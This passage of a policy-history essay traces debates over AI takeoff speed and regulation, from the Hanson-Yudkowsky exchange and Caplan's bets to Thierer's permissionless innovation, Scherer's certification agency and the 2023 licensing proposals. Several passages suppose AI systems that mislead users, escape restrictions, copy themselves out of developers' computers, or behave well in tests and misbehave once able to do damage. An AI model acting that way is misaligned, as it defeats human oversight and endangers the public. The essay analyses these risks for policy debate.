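According to Dai and Crowley's online reference entry, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the two men debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014. By then *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, had taken the argument to a much larger audience. Bostrom argued that the first project to build a superhuman machine might gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. Hanson, a research associate at Bostrom's institute, took the book seriously but still did not accept its central scenario. He had always found it plausible that machines would eventually do almost every mental task better than people, but he could not see how a single machine, built with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, would go within weeks from losing to one ordinary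 person to defeating everyone.

His George Mason colleague Bryan Caplan was more dismissive. Caplan (2016) listed unfriendly AI among several disasters he thought unlikely and asked pessimists why their favourite nightmare was more convincing than the others. Yudkowsky replied by asking which premise Caplan denied, starting with the orthogonality thesis, also prominent in Bostrom's book, which holds that a system of any intelligence could pursue almost any goal. This was a fair question, because general scepticism about disasters is a reasonable starting point but does not identify a mistake in a particular argument.

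Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes what an economy of brain emulations might be like. In his scenario, billions of copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people crowd into hot, dense cities and work for little more than the cost of running them. Output doubles every month or so. Ordinary humans cannot compete for jobs, so they live on their investments, and those who own nothing depend on charity or the state. Hanson expected most humans to survive because emulations would rely on the same property law among themselves, and robbing humans would risk damaging it.

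This closely resembles Moravec's story about robot industries, which had alarmed Joy. If Hanson is right about a fast takeoff, one machine is less likely to seize power, but humans would still be a small and unproductive minority whose safety depends on other beings continuing to respect their property. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson also argued for optimism on the grounds that wars rarely follow from differences between people who trade with and marry one another, such as the short and the tall. That comparison has some force for copies of human minds, but much less for systems that weren't copied from humans.

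In 2023, after ChatGPT had revived the dispute, Hanson restated his position on his blog and in the magazine *Quillette*. He argued that an AI takeover would require a long run of unlikely events. A system must find a method of self-improvement far better than anyone else's, and the method must keep working across a wide range of tasks. Its owners must fail to notice, and its goals must shift from serving them to something it would kill people to achieve. In case he was wrong, he proposed a special liability rule for developers. The weakness of his argument is that these events depend on one another, since a system that had become much better at most tasks would probably also be better at keeping its owners from noticing. Hanson also argued that much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future, because our biological descendants would come to have strange values too. That dispute, like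 Max More's with Joy, is about what is worth preserving.

### Caplan's bets

Caplan (2017) announced a bet with Yudkowsky on the end of the world. Caplan paid $100 up front, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI not aligned with human values ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date. He also wins if somebody uses a controlled AI to destroy the world in the way they intended, but not if somebody simply builds an AI and turns it loose.

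Paying early avoids the problem that nobody can collect after an apocalypse, but it also makes the bet much like a loan. Caplan said he was mainly betting that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent a year, the rate at which $100 would double over the period. Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he had lost two large bets in 2016, on the Go program AlphaGo and on Donald Trump's election, while Caplan kept winning. He wanted to use Caplan's luck for humanity's benefit, and he stressed that the bet did not necessarily express a strong view. The bet is therefore weak evidence of how likely either man thought catastrophe was by 2030. A Caplan win would also be weak evidence about the overall risk, because a takeover could still happen in 2035 and be just as bad.

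In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan described a second wager on the same terms. He gave Greg Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030. Because the bet runs for less than four years, Caplan would earn at least 19 percent a year, a much worse price for Colbourn than the one Yudkowsky accepted. Caplan conceded that AI had advanced much faster since 2017 than most people expected, but he still scoffed at the idea of extinction. He added that believers in doom should borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and that he had never met one who said they did.

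Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, tests a more useful question. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan says he expects AI, like electricity or the internet, to take decades to have its full effect. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if at least one year before the end of 2044 plausibly meets, in Caplan's own judgment, one of several conditions, such as a fourfold rise in the world's real output. On this question, Caplan is betting against Hanson's theory almost as much as against the pessimists.

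### The debate against the record

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky predicted the kind of AI that arrived. Hanson had guessed at brain emulation, and Yudkowsky had imagined a program that understood and rewrote its own code. Developers instead train large general models on huge amounts of text and other data. Both men can find support in this. The models' abilities depend on absorbing a great deal of human knowledge, which fits Hanson's view of intelligence, and training them takes resources that no garage project has. But the models acquired that knowledge through a fairly simple learning method, whereas Cyc's staff typed it in. The same method works for prose, mathematics and programming, which is the sort of generality Yudkowsky expected. He has since said that deep learning generalised faster and earlier than in the picture he defended in 2008.

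The narrow gap between the leading laboratories supports Hanson more clearly. OpenAI's models pulled ahead in 2024, and Anthropic's caught up after their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. Unlike UberTool, these companies sell their tools to the public, including people who work for competitors. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher and perhaps the model itself. This supports Hanson's prediction that information leaks, though competition that came from stealing a dangerous model would not be reassuring.

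It is harder to say whether fast progress in algorithms supports Yudkowsky or Hanson. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 training operations. Yudkowsky can point out that ideas mattered more than hardware, but Hanson can reply that the gains may consist of many modest improvements, which is how he thought innovation worked. Deciding between them would require knowing how much of the progress came from a handful of discoveries.

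The strongest evidence for Yudkowsky's side is that AI now speeds up AI research. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic. As the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that scores on a combined set of tests had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current speedup. The public version of its report omits the evidence that growth in computing power was not the cause.

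Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI would be progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had not expected this, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4 percent even in their most aggressive model. They all now think that, unless developers deliberately slow down, there will probably be AI systems in 2027 that do research well enough for a company to prefer them to the best human team.

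A less dramatic explanation is that Anthropic may have got a one-time boost from reasoning models, as OpenAI had earlier. In a November 2026 entry on a running LessWrong page, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous blogger observed that OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, and that nobody credited coding agents then. If Anthropic's speedup has the same cause, its rate of progress should level off at the new, higher level, whereas a real feedback loop should keep increasing it. A few more quarters of data would help to distinguish the two.

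If METR is right, Yudkowsky was correct that AI would take part in its own improvement, and that this would set it apart from Engelbart's mouse. But a speed-up of 1.7 is far short of a machine going from helpless to supreme in days, and it is happening inside a company with strong rivals, large bills and many customers. So far this looks more like what Hanson expected. But Yudkowsky's theory allows for a quiet period before a threshold, so the lack of an explosion to date is only modest evidence against it. Hanson's own theory also allows for very sudden acceleration, and world output has not come close to his two-week doubling.

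People inside the laboratories no longer treat self-improvement as a fantasy. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that companies adopt common limits on capability and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. Kaplan replied that developers must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight". If several laboratories are close together, as Hanson predicted, each has a reason to hurry, which makes such limits both more useful and harder to keep.

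### Those who doubt AGI altogether

Some writers in or near the tech-freedom circles reject the premise that Hanson and Yudkowsky shared. Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech scholar who has long opposed national control of the internet, published *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. Its subtitle calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". Mueller identifies three fallacies: that machines can have general intelligence in the human sense, that they will acquire human-like goals and a wish to survive, and that superior calculation brings power over the physical world. Internet Governance Project (2024) released an earlier version of this argument. In Malone's account of the article for Georgia Tech, the better course is narrow rules for each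 field, with doctors regulating medical AI, for example.

Mueller's strongest point is about physical power. AI systems need electricity, chips and buildings that people control, which tends to get little attention in stories of instant takeover. His other two points are weaker, since a misused model can do harm without general intelligence or goals of its own, and a misaligned one can do harm without a human-like wish to survive. Rules for each profession would also leave a gap, since no profession is responsible for a general model that can break into computer networks.

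Brian Chau, who has led the anti-regulation group Alliance for the Future, makes a more testable claim against *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), an AI Futures Project scenario in which AI automates its own development and, in one ending, kills nearly everyone. In his newsletter From the New World, he called that ending "more grounded in severe mental illness than empirical reality". Chau thinks AI's remaining problems are growing harder faster than the tools for solving them improve. Other research fields, from antibiotics to railways, have followed an S-curve, levelling off as the easy discoveries ran out.

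The record so far gives Chau partial support at best. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. Progress was slower than they had forecast, but it had not levelled off. Epoch AI reported in April, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), that three of four measures of capability had sped up. An S-curve looks like an exponential until it bends, and Chau's historical examples do not show where the curve for AI will bend.

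Hanson's economics clarifies the point on which Chau's argument depends. Research can get harder every year and still accelerate if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. Copies of an AI are much quicker to produce than PhDs, but they may run short of computing power. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) considers algorithms that barely help small models but greatly help large ones. If most progress is of this kind, software cannot keep improving itself for long without more chips, so even a runaway laboratory would depend on the world economy, as Hanson said it would. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, given how companies probably measure their progress, and has asked them to publish the data needed to check this.

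## 2010–2022: permissionless innovation and its exception for catastrophe

While Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how fast AI might improve, Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, was developing a general rule for how governments should treat any new technology. AI was a minor subject for him. His usual opponents wanted to regulate video games, social networks and online advertising, and his rule fits those cases better than it fits AI.

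### Technopanics

In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, Thierer (2013) defined a technopanic as an "intense public, political, and academic response" to a new medium or technology, especially when young people use it. He adapted the idea from research on moral panics, which the British sociologist Stanley Cohen studied in the 1970s. Panics depend on threat inflation, a term Thierer borrowed from foreign-policy scholars, who use it for attempts by elites to create more concern than "a disinterested analysis would justify".

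The people involved reinforce one another's alarm, whether or not they mean to. Activists raise an alarm, and researchers who find a problem have a better chance of a grant than those who find none. Journalists report the most negative results because those sell, and politicians propose a law to appear to be doing something. Each round makes the public more anxious and more receptive to the next alarming study. In 2006 a bill to ban social networking sites in schools and libraries won 410 votes in the House of Representatives but died in the Senate.

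Thierer (2016) argued in *Permissionless Innovation* that people usually resist a technology at first, then adapt to it and take it for granted. In 1890 the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis called for regulation of public photography, but people soon developed etiquette for using cameras. When Google launched Gmail in 2004, privacy groups wanted to stop Google from scanning messages to place advertisements, but by 2012 about 425 million people were using Gmail.

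This is persuasive about cameras and email, but it can't show that any particular fear is excessive. Nobody can know that elites have inflated a threat until somebody has done a disinterested analysis of it. Thierer's cases also leave out warnings that proved right, such as the 1920s warnings about lead in petrol. None of the technologies he lists, from the telegraph to caller ID, could have killed millions of people, so the fact that society absorbed them easily is weak evidence about engineered pathogens. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) reuses his definition for AI but omits the words about the young.

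### The burden of proof and the value of failure

Thierer's book, which Mercatus first published in 2014, drew a rule from this history. He argued that innovators should not have to "seek the blessing of public officials" before they develop and release something new. He put the burden of proof on those who want a restriction, who must make a compelling case that the invention will seriously harm society.

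He put it there partly for a logical reason he took from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. An innovator cannot prove that a product will never hurt anyone, and a critic can always think of some way it might. A government that strictly required such proof would forbid everything.

Thierer's other reason was that people learn by failing. In 1988 the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had warned against "trial without error", a policy of trying nothing until its outcome is known. Under such a policy, existing dangers go on doing harm because nobody may test the inventions that would reduce them. Thierer's examples range from Thomas Edison's failed light bulbs to playgrounds, where children who have a bad fall before the age of nine are less likely to fear heights as teenagers. In May 2022 he applied the argument to AI in Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, citing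 the writer J. Storrs Hall's claim that regulation "clobbered the learning curve" for nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation.

Thierer proposed to address harms through lawsuits under the common law, enforcement of existing statutes, voluntary industry standards, education and social pressure. For wearable devices, he pointed to "Peeping Tom" laws, privacy suits and the standards that the testing company Underwriters Laboratories was writing. He had no objection to precautions that a family or company chose for itself, but he objected to imposing one level of caution on everybody because it ends experiments that others could have learned from.

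Permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle are less distinct than the book's contrast between a "frontier" and a "fortress" suggests. In Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), Thierer conceded that the precautionary principle comes in many versions and that both approaches leave a good deal undefined. Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, which presents a paper by Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir, criticised some policymakers for equating precaution with Luddism. That criticism is fair to much of the rhetoric but less fair to Thierer's rule, which always had an exception for catastrophe.

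### The exception

Readers of the first edition mostly wanted to know when governments should act in advance, so Thierer added a section on that question in 2016. He wrote that at least a light version of the precautionary principle could be necessary where an innovation threatened "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic harm". He suggested an "anti-catastrophe principle" for such cases and gave uranium and bazookas as obvious examples of things governments restrict.

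The wording of the test varies. A table on the same page adds a fifth condition, that the harm be "highly probable". Three pages later Thierer refers to outcomes that are immediate, irreversible "or" catastrophic, which could mean that one condition is enough to concern policymakers. Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* omits the word "tangible" from its summary of the test.

These differences hardly matter for most technologies, because nobody thinks those technologies could end civilisation. The two sides disagree about whether AI could. Somebody who accepts Thierer's whole case against precaution can still support licensing frontier models if they think those models meet the conditions. Mass death would certainly be tangible, irreversible and catastrophic, so the dispute is about whether the harm is immediate, whether it is probable enough, and who has to prove it.

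An "immediate" harm can be one that will happen soon or one that arrives too fast for anyone to respond. Thierer seems to have meant the first, since his table contrasts "immediate" with "distant" and "unclear timeline". AI plainly failed that condition in 2016, but the case is much harder to dismiss in 2026, when serious forecasters expect AI to match the best human researchers within about a year. The second meaning is the one that matters for trial and error, and a fast takeoff would satisfy it even if it were decades away.

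Requiring a high probability of harm would exclude Thierer's own examples. Almost nobody who wanted a private stock of uranium would build a bomb with it, but governments forbid such stocks because one person might. Thierer could better reply that everyone knows what a nuclear weapon does to a city, whereas people still dispute whether the mechanism by which AI would cause harm would work. But a danger can be well understood without being likely, so that reply is about the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of harm.

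### A break-even example

Some invented numbers show how much depends on these conditions. Suppose that a licensing rule delays the most capable models by a year, and that the delay costs the world $200 billion in lost benefits. Suppose also that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe without the delay and *q* is the probability with it, the delay is worth its cost when

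(*p* − *q*) × $100 trillion > $200 billion.

The delay must therefore lower the probability by more than 0.2 percentage points, or one chance in 500. The smaller the share of the original risk that the delay removes, the larger that risk has to be.

| Share of the risk that the delay removes | Break-even probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.2% |
| Half | 0.4% |
| A tenth | 2% |
| A hundredth | 20% |
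| None | No probability is high enough |

In the last row, even a 90 percent chance of catastrophe would not justify the delay, because the world would pay $200 billion and then face the same danger a year later. Reynolds's argument about rogue states implies that a delay at home might even increase the danger by giving the lead to somebody less careful. If the delay raised the probability of catastrophe from 5 to 5.5 percent, it would add $500 billion in expected losses to the $200 billion cost. People who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree completely about licensing.

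Both sides could also dispute the dollar figures. Thierer might point out that permit systems seldom end after a year. If this one cost $200 billion a year for 20 years and still removed the risk only once, the total would be $4 trillion and the figure in the first row would rise to 4 percent. The other side might answer that $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, is far too low an estimate of the loss from human extinction. A loss ten times as large would divide every percentage in the table by ten.

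Thierer's test has the same internal conflict as Max More's principle. He recommends benefit-cost analysis for deciding when precaution makes sense, but he also requires that the harm be highly probable. On these numbers, benefit-cost analysis could justify precaution against a risk of only one in 500. He might keep the requirement as a safeguard, because anyone can justify any restriction by multiplying a made-up probability by an enormous loss. That worry is reasonable, but the requirement would also rule out some precautions that benefit-cost analysis would support.

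Nobody can measure the probability of an event that has never happened, so the outcome often depends on who carries the burden of proof. Neither a regulator nor a developer can show whether the risk is above or below 0.2 percent. Thierer used this difficulty to argue that innovators should not carry the burden, but critics face it too, since they cannot demonstrate an unprecedented catastrophe before it occurs. A less one-sided rule would ask each side for evidence it could realistically produce, such as test results from the developer and a detailed explanation from the regulator of how harm could occur.

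### Scherer's agency and the first replies

Catastrophe was a side issue when these circles first applied permissionless innovation to AI. In June 2016 the White House asked for public comments on AI policy. Hagemann (2016), in *Public Interest Comment*, responded for the Niskanen Center, a think tank with libertarian roots, and mentioned fears of a *Terminator*-style future in his opening lines. Thierer and Castillo recommended "prudence, patience, and a continuing embrace" of permissionless innovation while the technology was at a "nascent stage". Thierer later noted with some surprise that the most restrictive proposals had come from worries about discrimination and inequality rather than lost jobs.

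The lawyer Matthew Scherer had published a more developed plan that spring. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, covered it before publication. According to the institute, Scherer feared that the legal system was not ready for the problems AI would bring. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposed a federal agency that would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban them. Developers seeking a certificate would submit their complete source code and test results, and the agency would then run its own tests.

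Developers would have a reason to apply for certification because it would limit their liability in court. If a certified system hurt someone, the victim would have to prove negligence, and a public fund would pay if the companies responsible were insolvent. The makers and sellers of an uncertified system would be liable even if they had been careful, and the victim could collect the full amount from any one of them. Developers could test uncertified systems in a closed environment without this strict liability. Scherer suggested that the testing rules might exclude computers connected to a network, or systems above a certain level of computing power. The limit on computing power anticipated the compute thresholds of the 2020s.

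Scherer chose this arrangement because he thought prior approval would be hard to enforce. People could write AI software in a garage or a dorm room, in several countries at once, using parts that strangers had built years before. This objection has become weaker for frontier models, whose training requires enormous data centres. Under his own scheme, the threat of a lawsuit makes a company careful about an accident that would cost it $50 million, but once the damage exceeds everything the company owns, further damage costs it nothing. He accepted that if AI "truly poses a catastrophic risk", the government might need something closer to drug approval, under which nobody may sell a product until an agency allows it.

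Elon Musk, who had suggested "some regulatory oversight" of AI in 2014, told a meeting of American state governors in July 2017 that AI threatened the existence of civilisation. Governments usually regulate after something has gone wrong, he said, but with AI that would be too late. Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, said he was surprised to hear Musk ask for rules before anybody knew what they were dealing with. Musk replied that the government's first task would be to learn as much as it could. Later that month Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook called doomsday talk about AI "pretty irresponsible".

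In August 2017, Thierer, Castillo O’Sullivan and Russell published *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*. They compared AI to the commercial internet of the 1990s, which had flourished under light regulation. They blamed much of the public's fear on films, though they granted that some expert predictions of doom were "more tethered in reality". They replied to those experts only briefly, writing that superintelligence was "not guaranteed" and that even human-level AI was "by no means inevitable". Both statements were true, but a danger can justify precautions without being inevitable.

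They also expected most AI to stay narrow for the next few decades. They pointed out that a trading program could not suggest three nearby Chinese restaurants, and that Siri could not decide between gold and Goldman Sachs shares. Five years later, ChatGPT could discuss both. They had rightly warned that nobody could forecast AI well, and they took this as a reason for patience. But an exception that applies only to immediate harm also depends on forecasting, because officials who expect decades of narrow AI will invoke it too late.

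Thierer and colleagues also misdescribed Scherer's plan. They wrote that proposals of this kind would require innovators to submit their technologies for regulatory review, and they criticised giving regulators broad powers to prohibit. But Scherer's certificates were voluntary, and he had denied his agency the power to ban because he thought it would stifle innovation. His reliance on the courts should have appealed to them. They could still have objected that strict liability for a whole chain of suppliers puts heavy pressure on companies to apply for certification, and they do warn in a footnote that overly strict liability can "dull innovation".

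### When the first error is final

Scherer's article also contains the main reply to permissionless innovation. He wrote that rules applied after the fact might not work, "particularly if an AI system poses a catastrophic risk". He distinguished loss of local control, where the people responsible for a system can no longer direct it, from loss of general control, where nobody can. Courts and regulators can learn from a loss of local control, but after a loss of general control they may have no chance to apply the lesson if the system's goals conflict with the public's. Thierer's 2013 article includes much the same limit in a line from the economist Tim Harford, who wrote that people can adapt only if they trust that they could bear the consequences of failure.

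The best defence of trial and error is that weak AI systems will mislead their users or escape their restrictions before strong ones can do so on a disastrous scale, and that developers will fix the problems they find. This is plausible if AI improves gradually and if strong systems fail in the same ways as weak ones. The case for permissionless innovation in AI therefore requires Hanson to be right, or nearly right, that takeoff will be gradual, although Thierer never argues this in his book. Hanson did not claim that the second condition would hold, and a capable system might behave well in tests and fail only once it had the opportunity to do real damage.

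Scherer's closed testing environments would let developers keep experimenting in places where their mistakes could not spread, much as drug companies learn from trials before they sell anything. Wildavsky's argument is strong against a rule that forbids trials but weaker against one that requires the first trials to be small. A supporter of permissionless innovation could reply that some problems appear only when millions of people use a product.

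Winter and Bullock (2026) propose a middle course, in which governments prepare to regulate AI without yet doing so. Governments could, for example, hire people who can test models, or draft rules that would take effect only after a warning. Preparing costs little compared with delay. On the invented numbers above, a $1 billion programme would pay for itself if it raised the chance of averting the catastrophe by one in 100,000. Preparation also fits Thierer's exception better than licensing does, because developers need no permission in the meantime and officials can start work before harm is immediate.

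Libertarians have reason to be wary of emergency powers prepared in advance. An agency with standby powers may look for an emergency to justify using them, and Thierer's complaints about the 2026 controls show how much he distrusts official discretion. There is also plenty of pressure to legislate. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which argues for legal restraint towards new technology, cites a count of more than 150 federal AI bills in a single two-year Congress. People who expect a fast takeoff worry instead that the warning will come too late for any plan to help. Governments would also have to agree in advance on what counts as a warning, or they would be arguing about the burden of proof again during a crisis.

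## 2023: the proposal to license AI developers and the case against it

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress for a scheme that, unlike Scherer's voluntary certificate, would be mandatory for the largest developers. He told a Senate subcommittee that the government might consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some threshold of capability, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing. When Senator John Kennedy asked what he would do, Altman said he would create an agency that could grant and revoke licences, as Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023) reported. According to SecurityWeek, he wanted the agency to block models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning models able to copy themselves out of their developer's computers.

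The law firm Pillsbury named four senators at the hearing who supported a federal AI agency, among them the Republican Lindsey Graham. Of the other witnesses, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, asked for something like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, while Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, "not regulating the technology itself". Altman's written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) refers to "licensing or registration requirements". This was softer than asking for licensing alone, because a company that registers only has to tell the government what it is doing, while one that needs a licence has to wait for an answer.

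In July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), a group of 24 that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, set out the reasoning in more detail in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They gave three reasons why frontier models were hard to regulate: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and copies can spread quickly. They thought self-regulation would not be enough and wanted safety standards, reports to the government and a way to enforce the standards, with licensing as one option among several. They also admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law. The definition left out specialised systems, so it would not have covered the drug-discovery program that generated designs for chemical weapons.

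Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced the most concrete plan on 8 September. An independent body would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, and could audit applicants. The plan was an outline rather than a bill, and Congress never voted on it.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October, required companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about the training run, how they protected the finished model from theft, and what their safety tests had found. Companies did not need permission to continue, so the order did not create a licence, though it is often grouped with the licensing proposals. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) uses the order as an example of a rule that makes companies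 report test results without giving the regulator a veto. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Carpenter and Ezell also observed that libertarian writers "quickly aligned against the idea" of licensing. One writer they cite, Bailey, had hoped in 2007 that the Singularity Institute would build a friendly AI first. The two sides met that September, when the Brookings Institution (2023) put Thierer on a panel with Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had published a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The libertarians' arguments probably were not what stopped licensing in Congress. Thierer was already discussing "why comprehensive AI legislation will not pass in Congress" on a podcast that December, according to the Technology Liberation Front blog, and Congress had failed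 for years to pass much narrower technology bills.

### Who would gain from a licence

Three weeks after Altman's testimony, Andreessen replied to the licensing campaign with *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay on the website of his firm, a16z. He divided the supporters of regulation into Baptists and bootleggers, a distinction from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported the prohibition of alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because it eliminated their legal competitors. Andreessen thought the bootleggers usually win. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers presented as a cure for banks that were "too big to fail", but he wrote that the same banks were now much larger.

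This could happen with AI. Suppose a licence costs $20 million in testing and legal fees. A company spending $2 billion on a model would pay 1 percent more, but a challenger with $100 million would lose a fifth of its money. The thresholds in the 2023 proposals would have exempted most start-ups, so licensing would probably have hurt companies just big enough to need a licence the most. Investors weren't the only ones with this worry. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, a group of Stanford lawyers and computer scientists, warned in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that some proposals could strengthen powerful incumbents even if they also served a legitimate purpose.

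Altman's later conduct doesn't clearly reveal his motives, though it is often taken as proof of a plot. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", as Fortune (2025) reported. His loss of interest in a licence is odd whether he had wanted it to keep out competitors or because he feared powerful models, since by then the competition had grown and the models had improved. The simplest explanation is that he adjusted to a new administration. IBM's testimony also counts against Andreessen's theory, since IBM is a large incumbent and asked the same subcommittee not to regulate the technology.

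Andreessen conceded that it was not enough to "impugn their motives" and that the Baptists might even be right. The main weakness of the objection is that people who profit from a rule can still be right about it. Companies that make smoke alarms profit from laws requiring them, and the laws are still a good idea. Likewise, a16z's investments would not show that Andreessen was wrong to oppose licensing. The theory of Baptists and bootleggers predicts how an agency may behave once it exists. That is a good reason to give the agency narrow powers, published criteria and a court that can overrule it, but the theory is not evidence about how dangerous AI is.

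### What enforcement would require

Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, asked what it would take to make such rules work worldwide. He mainly criticised Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that some inventions might destroy civilisation unless governments become much better at preventing it. Bostrom's options for preventing this included limits on dangerous information, control of materials and equipment, and surveillance that would let the authorities stop an attack in progress. Thierer argued that a ban on advanced AI would in practice mean controlling computing power, which has endless harmless uses, and code, which has no physical form. He also argued that governments would refuse to give up advanced AI while their rivals kept developing it, and that enforcing a ban anyway would require monitoring a large part of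 the world's computers and being willing to punish whole countries.

Some people did hold the position Thierer was attacking. Altman had said that "to be effective we do need something global", as quoted in DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues, whose 2024 primer on the "AI technopanic" collects the most drastic proposals, cite a plan to build tracking technology into AI chips and Yudkowsky's call to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". They also describe a proposal by the investor Ian Hogarth to confine the most advanced research to a single secure facility, or "island", and outlaw it everywhere else. Hogarth soon became head of the British government's AI taskforce.

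But the primer itself says that most people worried about extinction do not go as far as Bostrom, and none of the American proposals of 2023 came close to Yudkowsky's. Biden's order required a few very large companies to report on their own work. Thierer supported his claim that AI was hard to control with a 2016 article that said people could do AI research at home on ordinary equipment. That was true of much research, but nobody could train a rival to GPT-4 at home. He also wrote that the cost of materials would not limit the spread of AI as it had limited the spread of nuclear weapons. This has turned out to be wrong for frontier training.

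The objection becomes much stronger over time, because developers find methods that need less computing power to reach the same level of ability. If the amount needed halves every year, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 10^23 within ten years to cover the same abilities, and by then it might apply to thousands of universities and small companies. Yudkowsky accepted this, and wanted a ceiling on computing power that would move "downward over the coming years". If the threshold stays fixed instead, it will cover fewer of the models that matter. This has already begun to happen. By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations. A government can license developers without mass surveillance at first, but it may need steadily more surveillance to keep the licence effective.

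How much that counts against licensing depends on its purpose. A rule that works for only five years would fail to keep dangerous abilities out of everyone's hands forever, but it could still be worthwhile if the aim is to give the rest of society a few years to prepare before those abilities become cheap.

### Forecasts that nobody can test

Andreessen also called the fear of extinction unscientific. He asked, "What is the testable hypothesis?" and how anyone would know that the danger was near. He argued that AI "doesn't want" anything because it is not alive, and that the idea of a machine developing a mind of its own was superstition.

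Tyler Cowen had made a more careful version of this case in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, published on his blog Marginal Revolution on 27 March 2023. He didn't rule out catastrophe, but argued that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI, just as nobody living when the printing press arrived could have foreseen its effects. He saw extinction as one distant possibility among many, so he thought a long chain of reasoning that ends in extinction should not persuade anyone to stop. He also thought that a country which held back would leave the technology to China. Scott Alexander, a blogger who takes AI risk seriously, replied within days that Cowen had moved from "we can't predict this" to "it will probably be fine". Alexander wrote that people would know nothing about the intentions of an enormous alien spaceship approaching the Earth, and that this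 would not be a reason to relax.

Alexander was right that ignorance is no more a reason for confidence than for despair. But Cowen's essay is still a good argument against anyone who claims to know that AI will kill everybody. It is a weaker argument against people who put the risk at 5 percent, because a forecaster who admits to being very uncertain would find it hard to justify a number close to zero.

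Andreessen's demand for a test is reasonable, and for misuse it has partly been met. Guha and colleagues describe an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots about pandemics. The chatbots suggested four possible pathogens, explained how to make them from synthetic DNA and named suppliers that probably did not screen their orders. The students' teachers concluded that such models would soon make pandemic weapons widely accessible. Guha and colleagues then found much the same pointers on Wikipedia. Comparing the chatbots with what people could already do is roughly how such a claim should be tested, and it makes the teachers' conclusion look overstated. The result applied to the chatbots of 2023, however, so testers need to repeat the comparison for each new generation.

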